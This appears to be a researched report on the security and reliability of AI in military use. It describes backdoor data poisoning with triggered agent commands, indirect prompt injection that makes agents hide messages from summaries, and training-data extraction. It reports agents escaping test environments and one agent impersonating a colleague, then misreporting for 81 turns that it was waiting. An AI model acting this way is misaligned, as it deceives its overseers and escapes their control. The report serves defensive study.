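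Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of malicious documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, which would be impractical for the largest models. The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern, even when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. A defence ministry that fine-tunes a model on a huge archive of sound documents therefore gets little protection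 from the archive's size.

Gibberish is easy to notice, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was ordinary text that could occur naturally on the target's machines. When test prompts contained the trigger, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts, compared with only 13.1% for the smallest agent. If the tries were independent, a success rate as low as about 8% per try could produce the largest agent's result, but an enemy may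 need only one success. Without the trigger, the command almost never appeared, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests.

A share of 0.1% is a lot of text, about 100 million tokens here. But the largest model was still somewhat vulnerable at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

In other experiments, clean training weakened or removed the effect of the poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and a model eleven times larger kept less than 15%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted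 during fine-tuning, whereas the same kind of training made almost no difference to Hu and colleagues' backdoor. The experiments differ in the behaviour, the trigger and the stage of poisoning, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a frontier model, and a buyer can't count on later training to remove the poison.

Outsiders can also get text into the training data. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on public web pages and followed them through a typical process for collecting and filtering data. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 72% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an adversary would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is realistic for a state. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that filters for text quality let published poisoning attacks through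 at nearly the same rates as clean text. It recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from. Checking where it came from requires a record of sources, and Khlaaf and colleagues object that commercial models lack one.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot always tell them apart. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

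This is a particular problem for intelligence services because they have to read what their enemies write, whereas a company can block emails from strangers. In an example from IAPS, AI agents build a ranked target list from intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts. The enemy may have written any of the messages or posts. Armies have always planted false reports, and Khlaaf and colleagues point out that misinformation and military deception already make open sources unreliable. Unlike false reports, hidden instructions don't have to persuade anybody. A model might carry out an order addressed to AI systems in a captured notebook, whereas a human analyst would report it.

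The best measurement comes from a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). An attack normally counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of this in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant checking a user's email mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. If an AI agent summarizing intelligence did the same with a report of an enemy column, the summary would look complete to the officer reading it.

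All 13 models were vulnerable, and some methods worked on several families of models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. These rates probably overstate the danger of a single attempt in war, since contestants could see the conversation, knew which action they had to cause and could watch the agent's response. But an enemy can plant many documents. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 would work is 92%.

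Newer models seem harder to attack. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that two earlier automated attackers had no success against frontier models, although OpenAI's automated attacker reportedly succeeded. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, with British and American government institutes as partners.

An attacker can keep rewording malicious text until it gets past defences that look for it. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the most robust defences instead restricted where an agent could get the inputs for each action. In a headquarters, such a rule might let an agent take the coordinates for a strike request only from a verified database. An instruction hidden in a captured document then couldn't redirect the strike, but it could still distort the summary that persuaded an officer to request one, because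 a summary has to draw on the document.

The US Army has the same concern about the AI agents it wants to use to respond automatically to attacks on its networks. An official told DefenseScoop in August 2026 that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

### Getting secrets out of a model

An attacker can sometimes recover parts of a model's training data from its answers. Membership inference, a related attack, tests whether a particular document was in the data. If a model was fine-tuned on intercepted messages, an enemy could use this attack to learn which of its messages had been intercepted. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that neither attack requires access to the model's weights. They give no success rates, so the size of the risk for a military model is unknown.

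Retrieval avoids much of this problem, but it gives an agent live access to secret files. Contestants used hidden instructions to try to make agents steal private data, among other harmful actions, so the agent also needs strict limits on where it can send information.

### What military red teams are testing

A *red team* attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's SABER programme, which began in 2025, is meant to build an exemplary red team for battlefield AI. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reported that the programme would assess autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. That scope leaves out language models that draft plans in a headquarters.

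According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about its targets, to show how much an attacker's access matters. The team must also consider several sensors, including colour cameras paired with laser ranging on the ground vehicles and with thermal imaging on the drone. These conditions correct two weaknesses of laboratory studies, which often give the attacker full access to a model that uses only one camera.

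Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy could combine attacks. He also said there was no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in the field. No results from SABER seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether that has changed.

### Which attacks are realistic in war?

The table gives a rough judgement of the access each attack needs.

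| Attack | What the enemy needs | Likely to have it in war? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | A rough idea of what the sensors look for | Yes |
| Hidden instructions | Text that the model will read | Yes, but usually without seeing the result |
| Patterns that fool a detector | The detector or a similar one to practise on | Sometimes, after a capture |
| Adversarial policies | A copy to train against, or records of many fights | More likely for drones than for crewed jets |
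| Poisoned training data | Public web pages well in advance, or an insider | Yes for web data, less so for vetted military data |
| Extraction of training data | A way to question the model | Seldom on closed networks |

Capture matters most for systems that armies lose often. The attackers in Go had to run KataGo's network but did not need to read the numbers inside it, so a working copy from a crashed drone might be enough to develop an attack if the enemy could get past its protections. Without a copy, an enemy could practise on a similar system, but that works much less well. In Go, the attacker trained on KataGo won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong programs. People may adapt better than software, since the Go expert needed only game records. Enemy pilots could likewise study how a drone behaves in combat.

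An enemy who poisons a model's training data needs patience more than access. They have to plant the text before the developers collect the data, then hope that an army adopts the resulting model and that the trigger appears at a useful time. Poisoning therefore suits a state preparing for a possible war better than one already fighting.

Commercial foundation models also make it easier to rehearse an attack. An enemy can't normally buy a copy of an army's secret vehicle detector, but anyone can pay to use the public versions of ChatGPT and Grok and repeatedly test hidden instructions on them. The versions on military networks may respond differently, but the practice would probably still help.

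## Why are they harder to test than narrow systems?

Testers can run a vehicle detector on thousands of labelled pictures and count its mistakes, and the count holds until the developers change the model. Mistakes by an RL policy, a foundation model or an agent are harder to count, and the count is a poorer guide to behaviour in the field. The test conditions may not resemble the real ones, the system may change after it passes, one early mistake can spoil many later steps, and for most plans nobody has a list of right answers. Testers can still support narrow claims, such as that software will block any strike request without an officer's authorisation, but not yet a general claim that such a system is reliable.

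### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p, and testers run it n times without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the luckier the testers must have been, so they look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if there is a single failure. The same calculation gave the 10% ceiling for the 27 intercepts of Have Heat.

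The more harm a failure would do, the lower the failure rate has to be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) lists the safety integrity levels that engineers use to grade safety-critical systems. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule to the upper end of each range.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when called on | Clean trials needed |
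|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 30,000 |

Khlaaf and Myers West object that no democratic process has decided how much risk from military AI is acceptable, and that AI companies have set their own thresholds instead. They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Ignoring the comparison with humans would go too far, since a force choosing between a system and its current staff needs to know which does more harm. But they are right that somebody has to choose a numerical threshold, because without one testers don't know whether they need 30 trials without a failure or 30,000.

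The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same, that the test conditions represent real ones, and that testers recognise failures. Even narrow systems only partly meet these assumptions. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) criticises the Pentagon's technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale of technological maturity. A narrow AI system can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The paper suggests that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties, where a physical system might need only a few test conditions.

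### The same count, weaker evidence

For an RL policy, a simulator makes it easy to run 3,000 trials, and the policy stays the same once training stops. The weakness is again that the simulator differs from reality. Suppose it leaves out a condition that occurs in 5% of real flights, and the policy always fails in that condition. After 3,000 simulated flights without a failure, testers would put the failure rate below 0.1%, but the real rate would be at least 5%. Retraining also produces a new policy, so testers have to restart the count from zero.

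Repeated runs of a foundation model may also not be independent. Testers might write 100 planning problems and run each one 30 times, for a total of 3,000 runs. If the model handles a given problem the same way every time, they have learned about only 100 cases, and the ceiling on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.1%. Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks and ran each chain five times. They calculated that treating a model's 55 runs on the longest chains as independent would have made the margin of error look about half its true size.

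Officers can ask a language model anything, so it is also unclear what set of test questions would be representative. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design under specific requirements, and that no test exists for vehicles in general. By the same logic, a high score on puzzles or exams doesn't show that a model is fit to help find targets.

Memory makes agents harder to test because they can change between trials. If an agent keeps notes from one trial to the next, trial 2,000 tests a different system from trial 1. Testers can keep the trials independent by wiping the memory before each one, but then they are testing a system that no unit will use, because units want the agent to remember. Testing can also be risky, since some agents got out of their test environments in 2026.

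### Errors over many steps

An agent that rearranges a supply convoy may have to take dozens of steps, such as looking up stocks, checking roads and sending requests. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and nobody corrects errors, a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a small difference in accuracy on each step can greatly change how long a task an agent can complete. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes at least half the time has about ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 690 at 99.9%, but two agents with those accuracies would look almost the same on a test of single steps.

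*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to time, measuring a task by how long a person would need for it. If the chance of failing is the same in every minute, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks, and will succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that would take a person less than a minute. The paper uses this constant rate as a baseline for spotting departures, not as a law. It is still a reason not to judge an agent by the longest task it can complete half the time, since few commanders would accept that success rate.

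Both models assume that errors are independent, and the result changes a lot if they aren't or if the agent corrects some of them. The table compares three agents that each get 1% of their steps wrong.

| What happens to the errors | 50-step tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Independent, never repaired | 61% |
| Independent, 80% repaired | 90% |
| All in 2% of tasks, where half the steps go wrong | 98% |

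In the last row, errors are just as common but most tasks contain none. Trying again would do little for the remaining 2%.

Real agents seem to do better than the figures in the first row. Wan and colleagues predicted how often 19 models would complete a chain of tasks by multiplying each model's success rates on the single tasks. For chains of two tasks, the predicted and actual rates were both 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41%, but the actual rate was 74%. One likely reason is that a model that copes with the early tasks in a chain tends to cope with the later ones. Another is that the graders checked only the final answer and the steps that later ones depended on, so some errors didn't count. The gap of 33 percentage points therefore overstates how well the agents avoided or repaired errors.

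In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered when the world rejected an action or gave an explicit error. They did much worse at long preparations when no error message prompted them. An agent planning a convoy's route would probably notice that a database had refused its request, but would be less likely to notice that it had never asked whether the bridge was open.

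*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from beginning to end. The decisive error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes. The results suggest that giving agents more information won't help much if they ignore what they already have.

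They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A tester who graded only the result would have recorded one unfinished task and missed the change to the user directory. For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole run. It adds that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. A few catastrophic failures can determine the average harm s in the risk formula, and a test of ordinary size may not contain any.

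### Best performance and dependable performance

Developers usually advertise the hardest problems their models can solve, but a military headquarters mostly needs a model that gets ordinary things right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tests for this reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants.

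Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. This is a strict standard. If a model gets one question right five times out of six, there is only a one in three chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, are all right.

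| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind when every answer has to be right. The middle column alone makes the five models look almost equally good.

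GPT-6.2 Astra's errors cluster on particular questions. If they had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. A tester would still have trouble finding these errors, because when one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of questions, it usually failed on just one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried only those three would have approved the model. Different models also shared errors. In one family of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

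About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text and mathematics. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the share of families with 16 correct answers by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. If an army uses a general model to read maps or drone video, extra reasoning time may not correct the model's misreadings.

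These figures exaggerate how unreliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. The figures also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is worse than the best models on a single try. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly.

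Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents. Given five attempts per task, each of the 19 models succeeded at least once on 85–92% of tasks, but the share they completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. A programmer can often discard four bad attempts and keep the good one, but an agent that has already sent a fuel convoy down the wrong road can't undo that attempt.

Testers have to report accuracy alongside consistency, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency on a task as (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs in which the agent completes it. The score is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails.

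### The assumptions behind military tests

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how these problems affect armed forces. Command and control is the work of directing forces, from setting a commander's aims to adjusting orders as the situation changes. The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified the assumptions about the system that the test methods rely on.

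The starting point is the *assurance case*, a structured justification for trusting a system. It consists of a claim, evidence for the claim, and an argument that the test evidence applies to the system in the field. For example, the claim might be that an agent's plans for crossing rivers never exceed a bridge's load limit, and the evidence might be 3,000 trials without a violation. The argument would have to show that the bridges and briefs in the trials resemble those in operations, and that units will use the same agent that was tested. A *safety case* is an assurance case that engineers write to show that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one environment.

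Richard and colleagues conclude that agents mainly weaken the argument that test results predict behaviour in the field. Even if a system passes every test the rules require, there may be no good reason to expect it to behave the same way in use.

The researchers trace the difficulty of testing to seven properties. Agents remember things between sessions, change their own priorities, gain tools and data sources after approval, invent actions that nobody listed, choose what information to look for, behave more variably as a task goes on, and delegate work to other agents. These properties weaken eight assumptions, which the researchers sort into four groups.

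| Group | What testers assume | Why it may not hold for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent makes up new actions |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs | The agent chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are fixed | Others may join after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one process | Early differences grow, and memory carries over |
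| Stability | Evidence is valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents send each other free text that nobody specified |
| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and intervene | The agent may be too fast, opaque or changeable |

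One of their scenarios shows how testing only a sample of an agent's actions can miss a dangerous one. An agent managing the units in a theatre of operations proposes two changes. The first moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second removes the unit screening the main attacking force, an hour before the attack, and leaves that force exposed. A conventional test plan could class both as "reassign a unit" and try only one of them. If testers tried the first, they would approve an agent that can also propose the second. They could add a class for screening units, but they would first have to recognise the need for one.

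In another scenario, an agent maintains a naval task group's shared picture of the ships and aircraft around it. It chooses which radars and patrol aircraft to consult based on the gaps it detects in the picture, so any gap it misses stays open. It also passes its earlier inferences to the next watch alongside observations, without distinguishing them. An officer coming on duty might then mistake a guess about a submarine for a sighting. Neither the software nor its version number has changed, so current practice doesn't call for repeating the test.

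Composability fails when agents that work well alone produce something unusable together. In the river crossing, one agent could plan the fuel for the northern bridge while another planned artillery support for the southern ford. Both plans might be sound on their own, so testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two models each gave unsafe answers less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time.

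The study's researchers ran no experiments and mostly inferred the problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods. They saw only public documents, so classified programmes or test crews with undocumented practices may already have solved some of the problems. They also identify supervisability as a weakness but don't assess how to fix it. The study is therefore a good account of where evidence is likely to be missing, but it doesn't show that any agent in service is unsafe. Results from Kelly, Wan and their colleagues support its point about repeated trials, though only for civilian tasks.

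### Judging plans without an answer key

To count failures, testers need a standard for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, which software engineers call a *test oracle*. For an image detector, the label on each picture serves as the oracle. A plan for crossing a river has no such label, because two experienced officers may prefer different crossings, and the plan that either one rejects may still work.

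This weakens the 3/n rule. If graders notice only a share d of the bad plans, the chance that a trial reveals a failure is p × d, and the ceiling rises to 3/(n × d). If they notice half, 3,000 clean trials rule out only failure rates above 1 in 500. Graders also wrongly reject some good plans. If they reject 2% of them, 3,000 flawless plans would produce about 60 apparent failures, and nobody could show that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000.

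Some parts of a plan have right answers that conventional software can check, such as whether the lorries are too heavy for the bridge. Richard and colleagues also recommend judging the steps that led to a plan. Testers could require an agent to read the engineers' latest report before it chooses a bridge, and fail any run in which it didn't, even if the choice turned out well. This would catch lucky guesses, but it wouldn't show whether crossing the river was a good idea.

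Developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge, which makes it practical to grade thousands of plans. In one expert-labelled test that Richard and colleagues cite, no judge did well on all types of task. Rewording the grading instructions could change a verdict even when the meaning stayed the same. In another experiment, altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the rate of false positives by up to 90%. An agent could therefore pass by explaining a bad plan well. The researchers suggest using AI judges to explore behaviour and pick out runs for people to examine, but not to certify a system.

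### Evidence that expires

A test result applies to the version tested. If testers had to repeat 3,000 trials for a new model within 30 days, the Pentagon's target for adopting new frontier models, they would need to run 100 a day. If an expert needed 15 minutes to judge each plan, a single task would require 25 hours of expert work a day.

An agent's behaviour can also change in ways that are less visible than a model swap, such as when somebody edits its standing instructions, connects a new tool or lets its memory fill up. Armed forces could freeze the memory, but the system in the naval scenario could then no longer carry the operational picture from one watch to the next, which is its purpose.

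Richard and colleagues propose treating approval as temporary. Each piece of evidence would have an expiry condition and a named owner. A measured change in the system's behaviour would reopen the approval, even if nobody had declared a new version. They borrow part of this from medical regulation, where a manufacturer can agree in advance on a limited range of changes.

They also suggest keeping a *frozen twin*, a copy of the system exactly as the testers approved it, and giving it a sample of the inputs that the working system receives. If the two begin to give different answers, the working system has changed. The change may be an improvement, for example if the working system has been updated to account for a bridge that collapsed yesterday, so somebody still has to find out why the answers differ.

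### What testers can still do

Richard and colleagues replace the broad claim that a system is safe with ten narrower ones. The first three are that the agent has a limited role, that testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps behind it, and that software checks high-consequence actions before they happen. The next three require testers to tell a real change in behaviour from random variation, find its cause, and correct it everywhere in time. The last four, which apply to groups of agents, require testers to measure how the group differs from its members, observe the messages between them, trace a failure to its origin, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group. Many of the methods for supporting these claims are new and untried in command and control, but several established practices already help.

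**Staged simulation**, as with the X-62A, lets testers save expensive flight trials for systems that pass cheaper simulated ones. The real flights are too few to establish a low failure rate by themselves, so they are useful mainly for checking the simulator.

**Independent safety limits** greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 300 clean trials show that an agent tries to break a rule in at most 1 use in 100, and 3,000 more show that a separate program misses at most 1 such attempt in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a forbidden action gets through in roughly 1 use in 100,000. Showing this by testing the whole system directly would take 300,000 clean trials. But the program has to be truly separate. If it uses the same wrong map as the agent, it will let the agent's mistake through. It can also enforce only rules that somebody can write precisely, such as which actions need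 prior authorisation, and not instructions like "choose a sensible plan".

**Bounded missions** make it easier to test a system under representative conditions. Developers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, then sample situations within those limits. An army could similarly restrict an agent to drafting supply requests for one brigade from two named databases. Such limits work less well for broader command tasks, because an enemy will try to create situations outside them, and commanders may be tempted to use a working agent for something its testers never tried.

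Testers can run an agent repeatedly on the same problem to measure how much it varies when nothing has changed. They need this measurement before they can tell whether a later difference is a fault or ordinary variation. To learn about failure rates as well, they have to add new problems.

**Monitoring in service** is the only way to test an agent under fully real conditions, but it detects changes slowly. Suppose a unit uses an agent 100 times a day and its failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000. The expected number of failures in a month rises from three to six, but even at the old rate, chance would produce six or more in about one month in 12. The monthly count also includes only the failures that somebody notices. Monitors that keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline, so they need a fixed reference such as the frozen twin.

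## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some errors, but no armed force has published how many. In experiments, people sometimes abandon a correct answer because a machine gave them a wrong one. In the best-documented case from the war with Iran, American forces struck a primary school in Minab, even though an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Having a person approve each strike is therefore not enough, because catching errors also depends on what that person can see, how long they have, and what they expect the software to have checked already.

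### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a system recommends striking a building that it lists as a command post, but the building is now a clinic. To stop the strike, an officer needs time to investigate and information the system didn't use, such as a recent photograph. Rereading the record behind the recommendation would only confirm the mistake. The officer also needs the authority to hold the strike on suspicion, without first proving the system wrong. Finally, they need a sense of when the system fails. If they know that it doesn't check the age of its records, they can check the date themselves.

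A reviewer who lacks any one of these will probably miss the error. If each of the four is in place 80% of the time, independently of the others, a reviewer has all four only 41% of the time. So c, the share of failures caught, can't be much higher than 41%. Giving every reviewer enough time would raise the chance of having all four only to 51%.

IAPS points out that the software also shapes the decision before the officer sees it. An officer given three ways to strike a building may not ask whether to strike it at all. People also accept advice more readily when it matches what they already believe, and a language model that tends to agree with its user makes this worse. Officers who leave the analysis to software for years may lose the skill to check it.

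### Why better systems can get less scrutiny

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning. The opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting advice that deserves trust.

Automation bias is older than foundation models. In 2003, failures in the American Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the accidents as combined failures of people and machines, made more likely by the practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

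Automation bias can grow as a system improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. One likely reason is that checking a more accurate system rarely turns up a mistake. An officer who thoroughly checks 50 recommendations a day will find about five bad ones if the system fails 10% of the time. If it fails once in 1,000 times, the officer will find about one every 20 working days, and may start to skim.

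The table uses invented numbers to show what this does to the errors that get through.

| System and reviewers | Failure rate | Share caught | Errors that get through per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, careful reviewers | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Better system, equally careful reviewers | 4% | 80% | 8 |
| Better system, less careful reviewers | 4% | 40% | 24 |
| Much better system, no review | 1% | 0% | 10 |

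In the third row, the new system makes 60% fewer mistakes than the old one, but more mistakes take effect. The last row shows the limit of this argument. If a new system makes fewer mistakes than the old system's reviewers let through, it does better even if nobody checks it. But a force can't tell which row it is in without measuring both the system's error rate and the share of errors its reviewers catch. It could measure the share caught by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers stop. This would also give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

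### Experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a teammate described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep their first answer or switch.

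People's willingness to switch after AI advice depended on how familiar they were with AI. The estimated chance of switching was 19% for the least familiar, peaked at 29% for people with moderate familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it. If the same is true of soldiers, a quick introduction to AI could make them less critical of it than no introduction.

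Switching isn't necessarily an error, since some of the advice was right. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Switching more often is sensible if you know you are bad at the task. The curve therefore measures how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the advice in those rounds was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These estimates adjust for practice scores, knowledge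 of AI and attitudes to it, age and sex.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the young civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Military training may explain both differences, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove it. The two surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, which is about what guessing would produce.

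The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to count cadets who were right from the start, and so had no reason to switch, as having rejected the advice. It covers 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice. The same method would make the rates of following wrong advice too low, because someone who already had the wrong answer couldn't switch to it.

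Real reviewers may do worse than the cadets. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an officer using a targeting system often sees its recommendation first. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people would be less careful with a system that was nearly always right. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission. But real reviewers usually have more than ten seconds and colleagues to ask.

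Neither experiment tested advice from a language model, which can give reasons as well as an answer. Those reasons may help a reviewer find a mistake or make it more convincing. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the best designs push users to verify the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

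In at least one serious military case, a US special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. US forces nearly boarded the ship.

### How many minutes for each target?

Of the things a reviewer needs, time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a headquarters has 20 review teams working round the clock (an invented number, because the real one isn't public). Together, the teams have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes a day.

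| Targets in 24 hours | Minutes for each target |
|---|---|
| 340, the average in the campaign against Iran | 85 |
| 1,000, roughly the first day of that campaign | 29 |
| 5,000, the capacity that an official described to Manson | Under 6 |

If a proper check takes 20 minutes, 20 teams can manage 1,000 targets but not 5,000, which would take about 70 teams. The average time per target also overstates the time available during the busiest hours. If half of the 1,000 targets arrived in the first four hours, the teams would have less than ten minutes for each.

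Reviewers can spread their work over a longer period if they know the targets in advance. Staff at a headquarters can check a building months before a war, but a missile launcher may move within the hour. The number of targets struck on the first day therefore doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each one.

Extra review time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at new evidence. Two reviewers who spend half an hour on the same outdated record will agree with it, while a third who spends five minutes on a recent satellite image may see that the record is wrong.

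### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, a wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

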